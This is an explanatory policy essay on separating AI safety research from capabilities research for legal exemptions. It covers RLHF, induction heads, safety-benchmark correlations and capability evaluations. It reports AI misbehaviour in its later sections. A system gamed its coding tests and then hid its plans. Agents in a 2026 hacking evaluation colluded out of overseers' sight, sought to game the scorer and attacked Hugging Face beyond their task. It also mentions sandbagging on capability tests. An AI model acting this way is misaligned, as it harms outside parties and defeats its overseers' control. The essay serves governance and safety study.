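# Exempting AI safety research from limits on capabilities research

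## What the law would have to separate, and why it matters now

Lawmakers and AI companies are considering rules that would slow research on making artificial intelligence more capable while allowing research on making it safe to continue. Such a rule needs a legal way to tell the two apart. It would be hard to apply to particular projects because much of the work inside AI companies fits both descriptions.

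Suppose that a law pauses capabilities research, and an inspector finds a company using ten thousand chips to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to notice and admit false steps in its own reasoning. The head of the project reasonably calls this honesty research, because a model that admits its mistakes is less likely to mislead the people who rely on it. But a model that notices its mistakes can also correct them, so it will probably get better at mathematics, programming and perhaps designing other AI systems. The inspector must decide from the code, the logs and the team's emails whether the training may continue.

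### Two kinds of research that overlap

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. An example is building a monitor that watches what an AI agent does and stops the agent when it tries to enter a computer it has no permission to use. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or makes them cheaper to train or run. An example is developing a training method that reaches the same test scores with half the compute (the computing power used to train or run a model).

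Spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety research, intended or not. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), an early attempt to separate safety from capabilities, calls this "general capabilities externalities". For example, learning people's preferences from their feedback and choices is a safety goal, but developers also use the idea to improve search engines, advertising systems and translation software.

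These definitions can overlap because safety research depends on an aim and capabilities research on a result. The honesty experiment can be both without anyone lying about it. Capabilities research can also improve safety scores. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure progress on safety, points out that a more capable model may be more truthful, while the same gain in ability raises the risk that someone will turn the model into a weapon. A company could therefore make a model more capable overall, publish the improved truthfulness score and present the whole effort as safety work.

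The scope of "safety" is also unclear. Experts told Axios, in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), that a broad definition could include models that give instructions for building weapons, while a narrower one might exclude bias in automated decisions. If a statute exempts "safety research" without defining it, the inspector has to guess whether a study of biased hiring software counts.

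Most of the disputes concern three kinds of technical work on AI models. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. A training process adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs score well, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is about to state something false, and watch for it. An engineer may be able to use the same knowledge to build a better model.

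Alignment training adjusts a model to pursue the goals its designers intend, which is close to Stamos's definition of alignment in the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*. In a common version, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The same method can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to write a better business letter.

Capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network. A careless test will miss abilities that a determined user would find, so evaluators prompt, train or equip the model to find the most it can do, which is called elicitation. Anyone who wants a stronger model can use what the evaluators learn.

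### Five legal tests

An inspector needs something to examine when deciding whether research is exempt. Lawmakers have five broad options for what that could be, and the honesty experiment would qualify more easily under some than under others.

A purpose test exempts research based on what it is for. A clause might read: *This Act does not apply to research whose primary purpose is to reduce the risk of harm from AI systems.* The honesty experiment passes because of the company's own memo. The obvious abuse is that a company can write down whatever purpose suits the law. Its emails may reveal a different one, but the inspector will often find researchers who sincerely wanted both a more honest model and a better one.

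HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, already uses wording of this kind. It offers protection for "Good Faith AI Research", which it defines partly by purposes such as testing a system and correcting its flaws. Researchers must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to promote safety or security. Withholding the findings until someone pays may count against them. These conditions are more reliable than a statement of purpose because conduct leaves evidence that an inspector can check.

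An activity test exempts listed kinds of work, such as interpretability, capability evaluation, monitoring, and training a model to refuse harmful requests, regardless of the researcher's motive. There is a decent argument for sorting research by field. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) starts from the observation that the danger of sharing safety research depends on the area, because some areas can advance dangerous capabilities more than others. But a company can abuse the test by mislabeling a project as something on the list, for example by building a model with stronger reasoning and calling it a monitor.

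A list can also cover too much. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a questionnaire that asks researchers whether their work advances any of a long list of general capabilities. It covers planning, efficiency and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same), as well as helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". The questionnaire was written to help researchers reflect, not as law, but a legislature that used its list for a ban would stop a good deal of alignment training.

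Under an effect test, the exemption depends on what the research can be expected to produce, or did produce. The law could say, for example, that research is exempt unless a competent expert would expect it to substantially increase what a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) can do. This test comes closest to the law's purpose. The inspector could compare the model's mathematics and programming scores before and after the honesty training, and weigh any rise against the improvement in honesty. *X-Risk Analysis* similarly recommends that researchers improve the ratio of safety to capability and, if they want to be especially careful, avoid capability gains altogether.

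Timing makes an exemption hard to judge, because the inspector has only a forecast before the experiment, and afterwards the stronger model already exists. It also matters a lot who makes the forecast. *A Multi-Level Framework* says that its own work helps safety more than capabilities, and nearly any applicant would say the same. A cruder abuse is to rig the measurement, by training a model to do badly on the test or by splitting one project into ten pieces that each have a negligible effect. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is fairly optimistic about catching deliberate underperformance. Auditors could train the model further on the relevant tasks, and AI reviewers could search the company's research for signs of the trick. These checks are only proposals, though, and they would do nothing to stop a company from splitting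 up a project.

An actor test is the easiest to apply, because the inspector only has to find out who is doing the work: *This Act does not apply to research by an accredited university or a registered non-profit organisation.* Under this clause, the honesty experiment would not be exempt, however safe it is, because a company runs it. It would be exempt if the company paid a friendly institute to hire the same people and run the same code. According to *Safetywashing*, research from safety teams or famous safety researchers already often gets the safety label by default. A clause that exempted company "safety teams" would write that default into law, and companies would presumably rename some teams to qualify.

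The last option is an openness test: *Research is exempt if the developer publishes its methods, code and results within sixty days.* The AI Futures Project favours a version of this because the regulator would not have to classify research at all. A company that did capabilities research in the open would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. A company could abuse the test by publishing an account that leaves out whatever made the method work. Full publication, on the other hand, would spread any real capability gain to everybody. The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less useful.

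The honesty experiment therefore passes the test of purpose, fails the test of the company's identity, and could pass or fail the other three. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, suggests judging a law's definition of the models it covers partly by how well the definition tracks risk and resists circumvention. The same standards suit a definition of research, but here they conflict. Registration as a university is hard to fake but has little to do with danger. A test based on expected effect would track danger much better, but the company knows far more about that effect than the inspector does. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find the distinction very difficult to draw, both because of this gap in knowledge and because most research will probably mix safety and capabilities work. Mismatches between a rule's wording and its purpose are common, and LawAI calls them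 the "governance misspecification problem".

### What passing the test would mean, and what mistakes would cost

Lawmakers must also decide what legal treatment a qualifying project gets. An exemption frees an activity from a rule that would otherwise cover it. The company decides for itself that it qualifies, starts work, and defends that decision if an inspector questions it.

Being exempt from a rule is different from the rule not applying at all, and the difference has already mattered to AI researchers. American copyright law forbids breaking technical locks on software. The Copyright Office took the view that several common ways of testing AI models do not break these locks. In *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this because researchers threatened under that provision may now have an answer, but stressed that the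 Office had granted no exemption and that a gap in their protection remained.

A safe harbour is a promise that nobody will sue or punish a person who meets stated conditions. It suits people who would otherwise avoid useful work out of fear. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, complained that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so outsiders who tested a model risked a ban or a lawsuit. Under a safe harbour, a researcher only has to show that they met the conditions, not that the terms never applied.

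A licensing law would require permission in advance, so the ten thousand chips would sit idle until an official had approved the honesty experiment. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI research, calls this approval regulation. It considers the approach sound policy and identifies the limits on how agencies may make rules as the largest obstacle. The study also supports classifying dangerous research, which means keeping it secret, but expects this to raise more serious constitutional problems, because American courts presume that a government order forbidding speech in advance is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

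Whichever form the law takes, the inspector can mistakenly allow disguised capabilities work or block real safety work. Stricter tests reduce the first error but increase the second, and only better evidence reduces both.

A cautious law should guard against disguised capabilities work, because a discovery is hard to take back, but it should also leave room for safety work, because blocking it would undermine the reason for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done so little with the extra time. Today's models offer a great deal to study, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies such a law would bind, and has an interest in keeping its research going. The point holds anyway, because if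 a pause also stops safety research, the danger will be much the same when it ends.

The AI Futures Project leans the other way if it has to choose. In discussing limits on using AI to automate AI research, it would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It would then be accepting a rule that blocks much safety research in order to stop capabilities research from passing as safety research.

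### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently this was mostly a question for researchers choosing their own projects. Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. New models were also arriving more often. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

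More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded auditors, outside inspectors with employee-like access to a company's systems, which made the inspector in the opening example more plausible. The proposals that followed were for bans, waiting periods or reserved compute, and how each would work depends on what counts as safety research.

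As of early December 2026, no American law in force appears to restrict capabilities research as such. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Federal review of new models before release is voluntary. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but a power to block a model is not a limit on research. The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to systems and models that reach the market, and it has a research exemption.

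California may act first. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The legislative session is just starting, and the bills may change a great deal or fail.

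One provision would make the definitions matter even before any limit took effect. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly figures on how much compute they devote to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them. The company with the honesty experiment would have to count its ten thousand chips as safety or capabilities, or find a defensible way to divide them.

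## Whether interpretability and alignment research make models more capable

To divide its chips this way, a company would need to know how much its safety research adds to capability. Learning from human feedback and interpretability both have enough history to check. In both fields, work that began as safety research helped make models more capable, although it is harder to say by how much.

### Learning from human feedback

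In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to do whatever earns more of it. Somebody has to write a formula for the reward, but for many goals nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions became the reward. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what the system did. They could teach it a complicated new behaviour in about an hour of their time.

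Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that safety motivated the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The simplest plans for controlling advanced AI involve people judging what a system does. Most researchers thought this kind of training would be too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. A working version would let them study failures, such as a system learning to mislead its judges. An exemption based on a project's purpose would have covered this work.

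Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. People ranked the model's answers, and these rankings guided the training. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were more truthful and less toxic. People also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

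Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 depends on how capability is measured. InstructGPT did slightly worse on some public language tests, but users preferred the answers of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, which costs far less to run. An inspector who checked only the public tests would have missed the large gain that users saw.

OpenAI then used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, commenters argued about whether safety researchers had sped up the AI progress they were worried about. One critic thought that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment.

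Christiano thought supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples of conversation, would have worked nearly as well. On this view, ChatGPT took off because anyone could easily try it and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

The evidence the two sides exchanged does not settle this. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 with supervised methods and its successor with human feedback, and Christiano considered the difference between the two real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the data or other methods. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". But it was a guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without human feedback.

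Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first thought. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano accepted that. The critic expected the $10 billion to speed up dangerous AI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, and a few days later without Christiano's own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano has an obvious interest in a low estimate, though few people know the work better.

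Another reply argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good, and that if they would not have, it did real harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it means the value of the work depends on what would have happened without it, which no inspector can observe.

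### From induction heads to faster language models

Most language models use a design called the transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention lets it look back at earlier tokens as it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how small parts of this mechanism, called attention heads, continue patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Nurse Okafor" and, a page later, "Nurse" again. One attention head has marked "Okafor" as the token that came after "Nurse". A second, the induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" again.

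Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that understanding structures such as induction heads would help researchers fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. Induction heads form abruptly early in training, and a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly. They also proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to learn from the text it is given. Their evidence was strong for small models, where disabling the heads removed much of this ability, but mostly correlational for large ones.

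The finding has held up fairly well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes disabling every induction head in several small language models and then testing the models on artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety.

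Engineers used the finding differently. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why by testing very small models on two exercises. In the induction exercise, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it was given a list of pairs, such as *a* with 2 and *c* with 4, and had to produce the number paired with *a*. Attention scored 100% on both, while the better of two existing state space models scored 35.6% on induction and 86% on associative recall.

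Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the most recent tokens, and another holds information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by other signals from the text to check for a match. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the exercises.

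The improvement carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The two earlier state space models scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a transformer of the same size scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. A larger hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

Interpretability mainly helped H3's designers choose what to fix, and most of the design came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues cited the induction-heads paper as a reason to think the exercises mattered for language. But the recall exercise dates from 2016, the layer's structure was loosely inspired by an older method called linear attention, and much of the training speed came from a separate algorithm for using chips efficiently.

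Two later papers used the same idea. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and described their design exercises as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" (the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations). At 335 million parameters, their design matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction exercise and a copying exercise to explain why earlier state space models could not select information to remember based on its content. Mamba, whose architecture builds on H3's, can do this, and it generates text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

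In *Interpretability externalities case study*, an online discussion of H3, one participant offered the reassurance that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted in the best models. Nvidia's recent models weaken that reassurance. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes language models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and "expert" layers, with a few attention layers. The expert layers use only part of the network for each token, and the Mamba-2 layers need fewer computing resources because their memory stays the same size however long the text gets. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, and Nvidia kept the hybrid approach in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

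The exercises have also remained in use. *Zoology* (2023) compares attention with a family of models that need less compute, attributes 82% of the gap in language performance to recall, and introduces a harder recall exercise. *MDN* (2026), which proposes another alternative to attention that needs less compute, still uses that exercise and calls it "highly predictive" of how well a model handles language.

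Nvidia's models might have been just as good if Olsson and colleagues had never published. Researchers had been working on state space models for years and already had the recall exercise, so they would probably have found the weakness anyway, perhaps later. There was a real spillover, but it was probably small and took years to reach large models.

### Correlating safety scores with capability scores

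*Safetywashing* uses statistics to examine whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable models. It derives a single measure of capability from the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The researchers rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. If *z* is a model's rescaled result on a test and *w* is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

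*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. If five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on safety, two neighbouring pairs have swapped places and the correlation is 80%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation with each other of 67.5%, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

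The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative number means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to deliberately tricky text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
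| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. This is a problem for an activity test, because a benchmark's field does not predict whether it tracks capability. ETHICS largely measures general ability and MACHIAVELLI does not, though both belong to "machine ethics". An exemption for "robustness research" would likewise cover both ANLI and jailbreaks, which differ in the same way.

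These figures describe sets of models, but an inspector has to judge a single project. The 26 models differed in size, training data and much else, so the high correlation for TruthfulQA cannot show that a particular team raised its score just by training a bigger model. The honesty experiment might raise the score by teaching a model to admit ignorance, without making it better at mathematics. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability, but a team could still improve it by making a model better at reasoning in general. The study also leaves out interpretability, for lack of established benchmarks, so it doesn't cover cases like induction heads.

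The calibration results in *Safetywashing* suggest that an inspector judging a single project should hold the model fixed wherever possible. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. Another, root mean squared calibration error, has a correlation of only 20.1%. But the Brier score may still be reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. *Safetywashing* is pessimistic about such comparisons becoming a norm among researchers, who have often drifted back to measures that reward capability. A regulator could enforce the practice by refusing the exemption to a company that did not make the comparison.

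All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. ANLI, for example, may once have measured something distinct from general ability. A law that named approved benchmarks would need regular updates.

### How much spillover to expect

In *X-Risk Analysis*, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for research that improves the ratio of safety to capability. This is a sensible goal but hard to turn into a legal rule. InstructGPT, for example, gave fewer false answers than GPT-3 and cost far less for answers of the same quality, and there is no agreed way to weigh one improvement against the other.

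In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan favour deciding project by project whether to publish. They distinguish interpretability work that directly improves a model, work that gives someone else the idea for an improvement, and tools that speed up ordinary development. When they wrote, they knew of no direct improvements, but they knew of two papers motivated by induction heads. They consider general discoveries about how models work riskier than a detector for one behaviour or another example of a known mechanism. They recommend that researchers show the riskiest results to a small trusted group first and publish the rest widely. They also suspect that interpretability had produced few capability gains because it was not yet good enough to be useful, in which case those gains would grow as the field succeeds.

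A more pessimistic participant in *Interpretability externalities case study* considered interpretability research harmful overall. They argued that any discovery can serve safety or capabilities, but most will be used for capabilities because more people work on them and the work is easier. The best reply in the discussion was that one more method may add little to capabilities research if it already has many ways to make progress, but a single workable method could greatly help safety research, which has hardly any. Neither side had much data on which effect is larger.

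Some people doubt that interpretability is the right category to worry about. According to one reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, researchers should hold back results that clearly advance capabilities, but that rule applies to any field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Potts credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to better models. Potts counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, which makes the field's record look better. A company could use the same broad definition to claim an exemption for a lot of ordinary engineering.

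Christiano argues that spillover from safety research is a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up. This was plausible in 2023, and it is a good reason not to worry much about spillover while capabilities research is legal. It is a much weaker reason to think that exempting safety research from a ban would be safe. If ordinary capabilities work stopped, spillover could be most of the progress that remained, and people who do want to speed up AI would have a reason to move into exempt fields.

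Some interpretability research has become more practical. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why a team that once pursued understanding for its own sake now judges its work by measurable tasks on current models. His first example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises safety tests as tests. Narrower work like this should be easier to classify, because the team can name the safety problem and show whether it has made progress. But a method that detects this recognition could also help an engineer find out why the model fails at programming.

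There is almost no boundary between safety and capabilities research when companies use interpretability in training. Suppose researchers find the internal activity that accompanies false statements, and the company then rewards the model for avoiding that activity. The model might become more honest or more accurate, or it might learn to hide the signal. In a comment that Hobbhahn and Chan published, Nanda expected that combining interpretability with human feedback could easily boost both capabilities and alignment, but still thought it important to try. A law could classify reading a model's internal activity as interpretability, and using those readings to train a model as training.

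### What an inspector could measure in advance

The company could begin the honesty experiment with a small pilot. It would give the honesty training to one of two identical copies of a model, then run both on the same tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The copies would differ only in this training, so it would explain any clear gap in their scores. The company should also measure running costs and ask users which copy they prefer, because the tests alone would miss a gain like InstructGPT's. If the company planned to prove the experiment's success with a safety benchmark, the inspector could check beforehand how closely that benchmark tracks capability.

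A pilot can still be misleading. The small exercises used to develop H3 predicted its performance on real text quite well, but *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) shows that a result can depend heavily on when the test ends. Several alternatives to attention that need less compute reached similar recall but learned at different speeds, so a test that stopped early could have shown a gap that later closed. The honesty training might also greatly improve a large model without improving a small one at all.

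A pilot of the induction-heads research would have shown no capability gain. Olsson and colleagues were studying models, and the gain came when other people read the results and built new ones. H3 appeared nine months after the paper, Mamba about a year after that, and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model in 2026. An expert in 2022 could have said that a general account of how models learn from context would interest designers more than a detector for one kind of lie, but could not have quantified this. Citations later showed the paper's influence, but not how long the same advance would have taken without it.

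An effect test is therefore more workable if it covers only the models that a project itself changes. It would then be strict on alignment training, which can improve a product immediately, and lenient on interpretability, whose effects depend mostly on who learns of the results. Rules on publication would suit interpretability better than a ban on the research. For alignment training, the legislature would have to decide how large a measured gain in capability to accept, because a limit of zero would probably have stopped InstructGPT.

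## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and protection for good-faith testers

A limit on capability gains is useless unless someone can measure what models can do, so a law that restricts capabilities research would almost certainly have to permit capability evaluation. But evaluators try to find the most a model can do, and some of their methods also make the model more capable.

### How evaluators build and run a test

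Evaluators testing whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack first decide how much ability would warrant action. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that substantial help to malicious hackers might count as an unacceptable risk.

The evaluators then write tasks that stand in for the real attack. One example is ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that Willison (2026) dates to May 2026. In each task, an AI agent gets software with a known weakness and has to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. A program scores the results, which makes it practical to run thousands of attempts.

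Next, the evaluators prepare the model. Companies usually train models to refuse to help with hacking and run filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Both would hide the ability the evaluators want to measure, so the evaluators weaken them or turn them off. Elicitation may also involve giving the model tools, a long time to work, or training on similar tasks.

The evaluators run the prepared model in an isolated environment and score its attempts. They should also read some transcripts, because a model can pass by cheating or fail because the task is broken. They then compare the results with the level they chose at the start, and the company or a regulator decides how to respond.

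A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Song and colleagues think current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They mention a system that was released before anyone discovered that it reliably gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. This is a good reason for evaluators to elicit harmful capabilities more aggressively, and for the law to allow it.

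Some evaluations need much less of this. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Some companies have used such studies to find out whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. The main result is how well the people performed, which is less useful to an engineer than an automatic score for ten thousand hacking attempts.

### How a test can help developers

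Elicitation sometimes involves ordinary capabilities work. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a determined criminal could make them. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and another to solve hacking exercises. The trained versions still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model already in use, which helped OpenAI decide that release was acceptable. The purpose was safety, but an inspector could not have known that from the code and the chips alone.

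A benchmark can also give developers a target. For example, H3's designers built their layer to pass the recall exercises. Hacking benchmarks can also become targets, because the ability they measure is both a danger and a selling point. OpenAI (2026) wants models with advanced hacking skills to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. A company with that goal has a reason to raise its score on a test like ExploitGym, even if the test's designers meant a high score as a warning.

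Finally, an automatically scored evaluation can be used for training, because it supplies the task and the reward that reinforcement learning needs. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss this way on hacking exercises, a common kind of evaluation. Scoring errors can then shape what a model learns. Song and colleagues describe a system that found ways to pass the tests of its programming work without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to disguise the plans.

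Critics can fairly say that evaluation researchers do some of AI developers' work for them. Someone has to define a useful skill, write hundreds of tasks that require it, and build a reliable scorer. If an outside institute does this and publishes the result, every AI company can use it for free.

One reply is that developers build such tests anyway. The largest companies do, because they need to measure hacking and programming ability to improve their products. The reply is less convincing for a smaller company that could not afford to write the tasks, or for a skill that nobody had thought to measure. As with learning from human feedback, the size of the effect depends on how soon someone else would have done the work.

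The better reply is that regulation cannot work without evaluations. Song and colleagues note that AI regulations and company commitments already require companies to assess risks, and that important decisions about releasing models depend on the results. A Massachusetts proposal would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. A cap on recursive self-improvement would require tests of whether a model can do AI research. These would be among the most useful both as tests for a regulator and as training tasks for a company that wanted to break the cap.

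This reply is a reason to run the tests, but not to publish the tasks and the scorer. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers cannot game them. Ideally, they would have outside evaluators test a model without seeing its internal numbers, and without the developer learning which tests they ran. A company would have trouble training on a test it had never seen. But secrecy also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

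### What rivals might share

The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Chinese and American academics. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors would want to share out of self-interest. It compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

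Song and colleagues place *some* assessment of dangerous capabilities in this category. A company or country that discovers that a new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn others, so that they can prepare. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". For example, a laboratory might tell its rivals that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but keep the training recipe that brought out this ability to itself. (Export controls may separately limit what it can send abroad.)

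This is a sensible rule for sharing but would be a poor definition of exempt research. The same passage of the *Singapore Consensus* calls for better methods of eliciting harmful capabilities, because current tests miss so much. Evaluators must find a way to elicit a dangerous capability before they can report it. A legislature could exempt the elicitation and still restrict who receives the method.

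### The evaluation that led to a break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left its usual classifiers off to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

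*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from more than a thousand transcripts. The investigators did the work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had started looking for a way to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally gave them impossible tasks. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days, although they recognised it was outside their assignment.

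OpenAI said early on that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who published a month later, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

An exemption for "capability evaluation" would have covered this project. So would one for work meant to reduce risk, since OpenAI was measuring a danger. Even a strict test based on the work's effects might have exempted it, because such a test would measure gains in capability, and the harm came from poor containment. The law should therefore exempt evaluations from limits on capabilities research, but not from containment rules or ordinary liability for damage.

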